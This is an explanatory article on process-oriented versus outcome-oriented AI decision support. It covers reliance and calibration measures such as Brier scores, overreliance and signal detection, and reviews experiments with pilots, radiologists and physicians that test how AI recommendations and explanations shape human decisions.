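# Process-oriented and outcome-oriented AI support for human decisions

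## The two kinds of support and how their effects are measured

AI decision support is software that uses artificial intelligence to help people make decisions they remain responsible for. Developers build it for many fields, including medicine, finance, law enforcement and aviation. Some systems give an answer, which the person accepts or rejects. Others help the person work toward their own answer.

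On a flight from Tenerife to Munich, a passenger has a heart attack over open sea, halfway to the European mainland, and the pilot has to choose an airport. Casablanca is closest, Faro in Portugal is about ten minutes further away, and the pilot could also turn back to Tenerife. A program on a cockpit tablet could score every airport within reach and recommend diverting to Casablanca. Alternatively, it could show a table of the same airports without naming one to choose. The table would list flying time, remaining fuel, runway and weather for each airport, and the program would colour yellow or red any entry that could cause trouble, such as a wet runway. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built versions of both systems and tested them with professional pilots in a flight simulator.

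### Definitions

The first system gives outcome-oriented support, which means it recommends an answer to the whole decision. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, calls such systems recommendation-centric and gives the example of a program that goes straight from a patient's data to a likely diagnosis. The second system gives process-oriented support. It helps with steps on the way to a decision, such as finding information, weighing evidence or checking one's reasoning, and may or may not end with a recommendation. Designers of process-oriented support begin by finding out which part of the decision people find difficult. Zhang and colleagues concluded that pilots struggled to pull scattered information together quickly, and that physicians who suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, struggled to know which laboratory tests to order and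 when.

A program that recommends a blood test is still process-oriented, because the test is only a step and the physician has to work out whether the patient has sepsis. A sepsis risk score that triggers an alarm above some cut-off is harder to classify, but in practice it is close to a diagnosis.

Process-oriented support tends to go with forward reasoning, in which a person works from the facts of a case towards their own decision. Outcome-oriented support tends to go with backward reasoning, in which the person starts from a proposed answer and checks whether the facts fit it. For example, a pilot reasons forward when they read the table, see that Casablanca is nearest and find nothing wrong with its runway, and backward when they read "Casablanca" and then look for objections.

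Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, argued that backward reasoning saves less work than it appears to. The person responsible must still judge whether to follow the machine's output, so they have to make the decision again and gain little from the machine's help. They attributed this to "output uncertainty", meaning that users do not know whether a particular output is a good one. Explaining how the model works does not remove this uncertainty. Even with a fully transparent model, it remains when the question has no definite answer, such as whether a borderline paper deserves publication. They argued that a design copes with the uncertainty if users can notice errors with reasonable effort, can correct them, and come to no great harm from those they miss; explanations help only with the first of these.

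However, the interface does not fix the direction of reasoning. Some of the pilots who were shown recommendations still reasoned forward, ignoring them until they had a favourite of their own and then checking whether the system's recommendation matched. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues treat recommendations as an optional part of process-oriented support, best placed near the end.

Many designs fall between a coloured cell and a bare verdict. The table below applies five of them to the flight from Tenerife, ordered roughly by how much of the decision the machine makes.

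| Form of help | What the tablet might display | What remains for the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Highlight | The crosswind at one airport, in red | Judge whether it matters, compare airports, choose |
| Evidence | Points for and against each airport | Weigh the points and choose |
| Critique | A reply to the pilot's own plan to fly to Faro: Casablanca is ten minutes closer | Keep the plan or revise it |
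| Ranked options | Three airports, best first | Pick one, or look beyond the list |
| Single verdict | Divert to Casablanca | Accept or reject |

Other writers divide the same range differently. *Sibyl* (2021), a study of machine learning in child welfare screening, separates machines that provide auxiliary information from machines that suggest decisions, and adds two higher levels in which the machine decides under human monitoring or alone. The business school publication Knowledge at Wharton distinguishes "attention signals", which flag a decision as critical, from "action signals", which prescribe what to do. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) makes a finer division, classifying tools by whether they provide, curate or interpret data, and by how early in a person's thinking the help arrives. Timing matters because two tools with identical content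 can work differently if they arrive at different points. The critique in the table comes after the pilot has a plan, while a ranked list may come before the pilot has thought at all.

Even the mildest forms of support, such as highlighting, involve machine judgement about what deserves attention, and that judgement can be wrong. In the pilots' system, the designers tied the marks to the type of emergency, so a crosswind of 16 knots was unmarked in normal flight but could be marked after an engine failure.

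### Where the distinction comes from

The idea of using computers to make people themselves better at solving complex problems is older than today's AI. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, traces it to the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who described it in 1962. Human factors researchers were studying the narrower question of whether a decision aid should inform or advise by 1990, when William Crocoll and Bruce Coury published *Status or Recommendation*.

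Information systems researchers began studying this question at about the same time. Mark Silver used the term "decisional guidance" for the ways a computer system enlightens or sways its users as they decide. He distinguished suggestive guidance, which proposes a course of action, from informative guidance, which supplies relevant facts without proposing one. In experiments published in 1991, Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat found that people adapt their decision strategies to the aid they are using in a way that reduces effort. This suggests that the form of support might matter even when its content is good, because people will tend to accept an answer if doing so is the easiest strategy available.

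In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens gave engineers a more general scheme that splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The marked-up airport table automates much of the first two stages but nothing after them, while "divert to Casablanca" also automates part of the third.

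Deep learning then made it easy to train one model to map raw data directly to a decision, and this became the usual form of AI support. In 2022 Buçinca, Chouldechova and colleagues argued in *Beyond End Predictions*, a short position statement, that this form had spread largely out of convenience, because developers had data labelled with final outcomes. The paper held that end predictions had failed to make people and AI together perform better than either alone, that they drew attention from the case to the AI, and that they might erode skill over time. It asked developers to first study what decision makers need, and noted that this could require new training data, with labels for the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

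Several similar proposals have followed, including Tim Miller's evaluative AI, in which the machine gives evidence for and against the person's own hypotheses. Koon contrasts "pre-conclusive" tools with "recommend and defend" systems, which give an answer and then explain it. The term "process-oriented support" comes from Zhang and colleagues, who proposed it as a general framework in 2024 after their work with pilots. Machine learning researchers use similar terms differently. "Process supervision", for example, means training a model by grading the steps of its reasoning instead of only its final answer.

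### Accuracy and the Brier score

The most obvious measure of support is how often people end up right:

accuracy = correct decisions ÷ all decisions

Accuracy is easy to understand, but it treats a hesitant answer and a confident one alike. Where people state a probability, researchers often use the Brier score, the average squared distance between the stated probability p and what turned out to be the case, y, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not:

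Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it occurs and 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Different faults can produce the same Brier score, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a standard decomposition to separate them. The method groups judgements into bins by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each bin and how often the event then occurred, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between the event's frequency in each bin and its overall frequency. Higher is better, because it means the person's judgements separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the cases. The Brier score equals reliability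 minus resolution plus uncertainty. Suppose a physician says 90% for half of the patients and 10% for the rest, and the true frequencies in the two groups are 80% and 20%. Reliability is 0.01, resolution 0.09 and uncertainty 0.25, which gives a score of 0.17. Correcting this physician's overconfidence could improve the score by at most 0.01, so any larger improvement has to come from better discrimination between patients.

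### Overreliance and under-reliance

Overreliance means going along with the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means departing from it when it is right:

overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ wrong recommendations shown

under-reliance = correct recommendations rejected ÷ correct recommendations shown

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, 208 people assessed claims using AI predictions and two documents of evidence per claim. They used the AI's prediction 73.4% of the time when it was correct, so under-reliance was 26.6%. Overreliance, the rate at which they used the prediction when it was incorrect, was 35.7%.

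Not all studies compute the rates this way. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on measures. Its formula for overreliance counts only the cases in which a person first had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one, and divides these by all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. The choice of formula can make a large difference. Suppose the AI is wrong in 30 of 100 yes-or-no decisions, and a person's final answer matches the AI's in 12 of those 30. The simple formula gives an overreliance rate of 40%. But if the person had already written down the same wrong answer in 9 of those 12 cases before seeing any advice, the AI changed only 3 answers for the worse. If the person and the AI initially disagreed in 40 of the 100 cases, the second formula divides 3 by 40 and gives 7.5%.

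Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023 that handle this more cleanly. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, counting only those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their answer, counting only those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. In the example, the person kept their answer in 18 of 21 such cases, so relative self-reliance is 86%.

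These refinements require the person to give a first answer before seeing the AI's advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. But asking for a first answer is a known way to reduce overreliance. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they make people think before they see or accept advice. An experiment that measures reliance this way may well find less of it than the same system would produce in ordinary use, where the advice is on the screen from the start.

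Judging reliance by results also has a basic problem. Zhang, following Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, points out that relying on a system that is nearly always right can be sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. Suppose two loan applicants have identical records and receive identical AI assessments, the loan officer follows the AI both times, and one applicant defaults. It would be odd to call the officer overreliant in one case and sound in the other. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person on that decision. Zhang accepts the point but keeps the outcome-based definition, because experimenters often have no clear way to apply the alternative, and chooses tasks with definite answers to reduce the problem.

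### Sensitivity and the evidence threshold

Two people can be equally accurate but make opposite mistakes. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s to analyze this kind of situation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses it to compare AI support with and without recommendations.

The theory concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scan contains a tumour. A "yes" to a true case is a hit, and a "yes" to a false case is a false alarm. The hit rate H is the share of true cases that receive a "yes", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false cases that do. In the theory, each case yields some amount of evidence, and the person says "yes" whenever it exceeds a threshold. True cases yield more evidence on average than false ones, but the two distributions overlap.

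Two numbers then describe the person. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) puts it, and expresses how well the person tells true cases from false ones. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the distributions:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

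Z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For example, Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.2) is −0.84. A positive c means the person needs a lot of evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means they need only a little.

Suppose two doctors each read 200 scans, 100 of which contain a tumour. The first finds 80 of the tumours and raises 20 false alarms. The second finds 90 and raises 34 false alarms.

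| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate F | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity d' | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Criterion c | 0 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Missed tumours | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 34 |

The two doctors are equally good at telling a tumour from healthy tissue, and their accuracy is nearly the same. The second doctor reports a tumour on weaker evidence, and so misses half as many tumours but sends 14 more healthy patients for further tests. If the first column described doctors working alone and the second the same doctors with an AI recommendation, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the AI had made almost no difference.

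Neither threshold is correct in itself. A person who wants the best expected result should say yes when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a true case as from a false one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the best value of β for the task of checking AI-assisted work, and for the scans it reads:

β = (share of false cases ÷ share of true cases) × (value of a correct "no" + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)

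The second doctor's threshold corresponds to a β of about 0.48, since β equals e raised to the power c × d'. If half of the scans contain tumours and only the harm from errors counts, this threshold is best when a missed tumour is about twice as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold also depends on how common tumours are. If only one scan in ten contained a tumour, the first doctor would still be right 80% of the time, but the second only 68%. A shift in c therefore shows that the person's standard has moved, but whether the move is harmful depends on the mix of cases and how bad each kind of error is.

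In a small experiment, a person might find all five of five tumours. Their hit rate is then 1, and Z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of tumours, which gives a hit rate of 5.5/6, or about 0.92.

The same arithmetic applies when people judge whether the AI has made a mistake. A hit is then rejecting a wrong output and a false alarm is rejecting a correct one, so H is one minus overreliance and F is under-reliance. The averages from the claim-checking experiment give a d' of about 1.0 and a c of about 0.13, which means that participants were moderately able to tell good predictions from bad ones and leaned slightly towards accepting predictions. A stern warning about AI errors may shift c, lowering overreliance but raising under-reliance, while only better evidence or better skill raises d'.

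### Agreement when no recommendation was shown

All the reliance rates apply only when the person saw a recommendation, and purely process-oriented support doesn't give one. Counting how often people chose what the AI would have proposed measures only agreement. On the simulated flight from Tenerife, eight of the pilots had a plain table of airports and no AI, and seven of them chose Casablanca, which the AI also ranked first. After an engine failure near Geneva, seven of the same eight chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, again the AI's top-ranked airport. In both cases, agreement with the AI was 88% and reliance was zero, because the pilots had reached the same conclusion from the same facts without its help.

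To detect an influence of process-oriented support, researchers need a comparison group that works without AI and a particular error that the AI's information might cause. If people with highlights make that error more often than people without them, the highlights are the likely cause. Researchers can also use sensitivity and criterion, which depend only on the person's answers and the correct answers, so the calculation is the same whether people saw a verdict, highlights or nothing. But these measures require a good number of yes-or-no cases with known answers. The word puzzles that Benk and Miller used easily meet that requirement, but diversions don't because most have no single right answer.

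## How a recommendation changes the way a person decides

Reasoning backward from a recommendation is quicker than comparing every option. A pilot who reads "divert to Casablanca" looks for problems with it and accepts it if a reasonable search finds none. But the pilot has then examined Casablanca closely and the other airports barely at all, so the check can show that Casablanca is acceptable without showing that it is better than Faro.

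### From the recommendation to the decision

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a value they have already seen. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured something similar in radiologists. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Beside each mammogram they saw a suggested rating, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

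Part of this drop comes from losing a helpful suggestion, since radiologists without AI would probably have scored somewhere in between. But wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy well below its level without AI.

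Moving towards a recommendation can be reasonable. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. It is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no. A sensible person would therefore need somewhat less evidence of their own to answer yes if the AI says "yes", and somewhat more if it says "no". The recommendation becomes a problem when it also makes the person look less hard for evidence. In a discussion of autopilots, *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek out other information or to think carefully about what they have.

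People have a reason to stop looking early, because thinking takes effort. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite evidence that people treat it as a form of labour and prefer mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis. A simple model of the choice is that a person checks a recommendation if

p × q × L > C

where p is how likely they think the recommendation is to be wrong, q is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and C is the cost of checking. Suppose an error costs two hours of later work, and a ten-minute check catches half of all errors. The check is worth making if p is above 10 ÷ (0.5 × 120), or about 17%. A reviewer who believes that the AI is wrong one time in ten will therefore skip the check every time, and every error will get through.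 In medicine the balance is worse, because the physician saves the ten minutes while the patient bears most of the loss. The model fits a pattern that *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports: the harder an AI's output is to corroborate independently, the more people defer to it.

### Why explanations often fail to help

The usual remedy is to explain the recommendation. In the model, an explanation can lower C by making the check quicker, or raise q by making errors easier to see. But it can also lower p, because a system that gives explanations seems more competent, and people check less when they expect fewer errors.

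In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) found signs of both effects in an online experiment. Two hundred people classified prices with help from an AI, and some also saw an explanation of which features of the case had driven its answer. The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. But people who found the system more transparent also trusted its competence more and felt that it bore more of the responsibility, and these attitudes were associated with more such switches. The researchers assigned the explanations but only measured the attitudes, so the links between attitudes and switching are correlations.

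Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that adding visual explanations did not remove the harm (as reported in *AI Consilium*, 2026).

Unlike a picture of the model's workings, citations let the reader compare the answer with an outside source. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested CORA, an assistant that answers dermatology questions and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions. After answering each question alone, they saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

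What the physicians thought of the sources strongly predicted whether they changed their minds:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians had good reason to take a supporting source seriously, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of raters found one and on 65.8% of the others. But when CORA gave a wrong answer with a plausible source, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. This is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign support at random, so a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

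Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, assigned explanations at random. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, either as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or as step-by-step reasoning leading to a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

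The researchers concluded that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their data give this explanation little support. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, so the groups received advice of different quality. The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the quality of the advice, but it had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where the output was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists also adopted wrong diagnoses about as often with faulty reasoning (30.4% of the time) as when the plain diagnosis came with a faulty explanation (30.6%). They did so most often with the ranked list, following a wrong first-placed diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time.

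Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, whom Benk and Miller cite, argued in 2022 that an explanation should help most when it makes the answer easy to verify. "Casablanca scored highest on distance and runway" gives the pilot little to check. "The runway is 3,700 metres long and you need 2,200" lets them compare two numbers, and a pilot who knows that the aircraft is heavier than usual will see at once that the second number is wrong. Many decisions have no such short check. A citation lets a physician confirm quickly that a guideline recommends a drug, but working out whether the guideline applies to this patient may take as long as making the decision unaided.

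People's preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a certain level, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some explanations showed photographs of similar plates with known fat content, and others listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Participants were better at noticing the AI's errors with the photographs, but they preferred the lists and trusted them more.

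### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

Most of these studies measured how often people followed wrong advice. Benk and Miller asked whether recommendations also change how much evidence people require. In their example, two forensic analysts use AI to look for a suspect in thousands of digital files. Both correctly name the same person, but one began with a suggested match and the other explored the evidence without one. If the suggestion has lowered the first analyst's standard of proof, the two will make different errors on other cases.

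The experiment used word puzzles. Participants saw 16 words, judged whether a given theme was present among them and, if they thought it was, picked out the words that belonged to it. Some puzzles contained misleading words that suggested a false theme. The AI's answers, which the researchers had generated in advance with GPT-4, were right 70% of the time. The researchers recruited 320 people in the UK, kept 290 after exclusions, and assigned them at random to five conditions. Each person did ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it. The table gives each group's evidence threshold c relative to the control group. A negative number means the group needed less evidence than the control group before saying the theme was present.

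| Condition | Help from the AI | Threshold against control |
|---|---|---|
| Control | None | n/a |
| Recommendation | Yes or no | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | Yes or no, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | Yes or no, with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Hypothesis-driven | Evidence and uncertainty to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

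Accuracy, measured with Brier scores, and sensitivity (d') did not differ significantly between conditions. All three recommendation groups had significantly lower thresholds than the control group, and the group that also saw explanations had the lowest. The groups with a plain or an explained recommendation also lowered their thresholds between training and test, while the control and hypothesis-driven groups did not. People with a plain recommendation were fastest, at 28.9 seconds per puzzle, and the hypothesis-driven group was slowest, at 48.5 seconds.

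Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and argue that high-stakes systems should keep people's evidence standards stable. The shift is fairly clear, but it is doubtful that it was harmful. Their model puts the baseline threshold at 1.16, which is very conservative. This is a regression intercept, so the control group's actual average may have differed, but it roughly indicates the starting point. Suppose a person has a d' of 1 and sees 100 real themes and 100 false ones. With a threshold of 1.16, they would find 25 of the real themes and accept 5 of the false ones. If the threshold fell by 0.34, the largest shift in the experiment, they would find 37 real themes and accept 9 false ones. Their accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%, a change too small to detect easily with 20 puzzles per person.

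By the formula for the best threshold, the more conservative person acts as if a false alarm were about three times as bad as a miss, which nothing in a word puzzle justifies. Participants may have been cautious because a "yes" meant extra work, as they then had to pick out the words. Recommendations in this task somewhat weakened people's strong leaning towards "no". The same shift could be harmful in a forensic laboratory, where a false match may send an innocent person to prison, and helpful in cancer screening, where a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm.

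The contrast between the conditions is also less sharp than it appears. The hypothesis-driven group did not differ significantly from the control group, but that does not show that it differed from the group given a plain recommendation. The difference between those two groups is 0.10, which is probably not statistically significant with standard errors of about 0.06. The difference of 0.25 between the hypothesis-driven group and the group given explained recommendations is much more secure. Benk and Miller also pooled the puzzles on which the AI said "yes" with those on which it said "no". If the two answers had been equally common and equally persuasive, their effects on the overall threshold should roughly have cancelled out. The overall drop suggests that a "yes" moved people more than a "no" did, or that the AI said "yes" more often.

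The paper also concludes that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. It bases this on the finding that task knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the threshold. To show equal susceptibility, the researchers would need to compare the size of the shift at different levels of knowledge. The experts were also members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle, and none was making a professional decision. In the mammogram experiment, which did involve professionals, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others, but still poorly.

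The lack of difference in sensitivity may matter more than the threshold. An unbiased AI that is right 70% of the time has a sensitivity (d') of about 1.05. If a person of equal ability combined its answers perfectly with their own, and the two made unrelated errors, the combined judgments would have a d' of about 1.5 and an accuracy of 77%. The real ceiling was surely lower, because the same words can mislead both people and GPT-4. Even so, the recommendations did not detectably improve people's ability to tell real themes from false ones.

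### When people make too little use of the AI

A study of wrong recommendations shows only one side of the balance, because most of a good system's recommendations are right. The two measures of reliance that Schemmer and colleagues introduced make it possible to estimate the net effect:

gain in accuracy ≈ (share of cases with the person wrong and the AI right) × relative AI reliance − (share with the person right and the AI wrong) × (1 − relative self-reliance)

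In the dermatology experiment, physicians were wrong and CORA was right in 23.2% of decisions, and the physicians switched to CORA's answer in 64.3% of these. They were right and CORA was wrong in 6.5% of decisions, and they gave up their own answer in 35.4% of these. The formula gives a gain of 14.9 − 2.3, or 12.6 percentage points, close to the 11.8 that Chanda and colleagues observed. The physicians resisted bad advice only about two-thirds of the time but still improved substantially, because CORA was right in most of their disagreements.

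The more accurate an AI is, the less people lose by following its recommendations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without a model's predictions. The model's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and in only 12 of these a pathologist lost a correct diagnosis by adopting the model's error. With so few errors, a pathologist who checked every prediction thoroughly would spend most of that effort confirming correct answers.

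*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that experts can make poor use of a good prediction. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, with or without the patient's clinical history and with or without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. Although the AI saw only the X-ray, it was more accurate than 78% of the participants. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's own reading would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

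In practice, seeing the AI's estimates did not improve the radiologists' answers on average, but seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did take the estimates into account, since seeing them shrank the average gap between their own probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. Their answers improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and got worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects cancelled out.

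To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines the two sources:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × weight of evidence from the AI + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the condition is present to the probability that it is absent. An ideal reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and counts only the evidence that the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists instead gave the AI's evidence less weight than their own (b was smaller than d), which the researchers call automation neglect. They also treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

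People can give an AI's estimate too little weight and still move too far towards it. Suppose a condition affects one patient in ten. A radiologist looks at a faint shadow and puts the probability at 10%, and then the AI says 50%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate multiplies the odds by nine, from 1:9 to 1:1. But the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so perhaps the estimate should only double the odds, which would give 18%. A radiologist who treats the estimate as independent but gives it half weight multiplies the odds by three, the square root of nine, and arrives at 25%. The AI's estimate has made this radiologist too worried. The experiment found harm in the same situation, when the radiologist was fairly confident and the AI was uncertain.

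The researchers then calculated who should read each X-ray, given how these radiologists behaved. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom the two together. This is stronger evidence for letting an accurate system decide some cases by itself than for having it give recommendations. The radiologists saw probabilities, so the experiment does not show how they would have used a plain "yes" or "no".

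People checking facts with an AI's help made a similar mistake for a different reason. In an interview in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described an experiment in which participants judged whether statements were true and could see the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. They sometimes overrode the AI even when it was 95% confident, and in those cases they did worse than the AI would have alone. Moehring attributed most of this to overconfidence, meaning that participants acted as if their own information was more accurate than it was.

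### Physicians with language models

Trials with language models show the same gap between how well the AI performs and how much people gain from using it. The first widely discussed trial used the GPT-4 of late 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnosis. The two groups scored almost the same, while GPT-4 alone scored much higher than either. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers wrote and refined its prompt, while the physicians had to decide for themselves what to ask.

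Later trials found benefits. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues trained physicians in Pakistan to use language models and then tested 58 of them (*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*). Everett, Bunning and colleagues (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025) built the AI into two workflows, one in which the physician gave the first opinion and one in which the AI did. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases to answer in free text. One group answered first and then saw suggestions from GPT-5. Scores are not comparable between the trials, because they used different cases and marking schemes.

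| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above the assisted physicians |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

In all four trials the model alone scored higher than the physicians who used it. In the kidney trial, some of the difference arose because physicians corrected their answer in only 85 of the 178 cases where they were initially wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. Only 1 of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion, but the 69 appear to include every initially correct answer, even where GPT-5 agreed with the physician, so this figure is weak evidence of how well physicians resist bad advice.

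In that trial, expecting a recommendation may have affected physicians' decisions before they saw one. The physicians who were about to receive suggestions got 25.4% of cases right with their first answers, while the group with no AI got 37.2%, although the two groups had similar backgrounds. Chance may account for part of the gap, but physicians who expected help may also have put less work into their first answers. If so, the rise from 25.4% to 57.5% exaggerates the benefit, and it is safer to compare the 57.5% with the 37.2% from the group with no AI.

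Physicians may also fail to notice how good a model has become. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to rate analyses of nine clinical cases, some by language models and some by other physicians. Models with higher scores on standard medical tests earned higher ratings, but each further gain in test scores raised the ratings less.

The results do not yet show that physicians should simply defer to the model. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used static written cases or structured tasks. In these, someone has already gathered the relevant facts, and in the kidney trial each case had a single correct diagnosis. On a ward, the physician may have information that the model lacks, as the radiologists with clinical histories did.

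Physicians who defer to a model also risk repeating its errors. Qazi's group measured this risk in a second trial in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Forty-four physicians, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

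That difference is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors did not worsen performance on the three cases without them, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. But both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial compares flawed advice with good advice and cannot show whether the physicians with flawed advice would have done better with no advice.

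## Whether the person or the AI decides first

The experiments described so far differ in when people saw the AI's advice. The radiologists rating mammograms saw a suggested rating beside each image from the start, while the physicians using the dermatology assistant CORA gave their own answer before seeing its answer. A designer can change this timing without changing the recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, distinguish AI-first from human-first workflows. In a human-first workflow, the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. Two other designs, advice on request and enforced delay, hold the recommendation back without demanding an answer. On the flight from Tenerife, the four would work like this:

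| Design | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI first | The tablet shows "divert to Casablanca" as soon as the pilot reports the emergency. The pilot accepts or rejects it. |
| Own answer first | The pilot enters an airport, say Faro. The tablet then shows Casablanca, and the pilot keeps Faro or switches. |
| On request | The tablet shows a button. The pilot can press it at once, later or never. |
| Enforced delay | The tablet shows a "processing" message for 30 seconds and then recommends Casablanca. |

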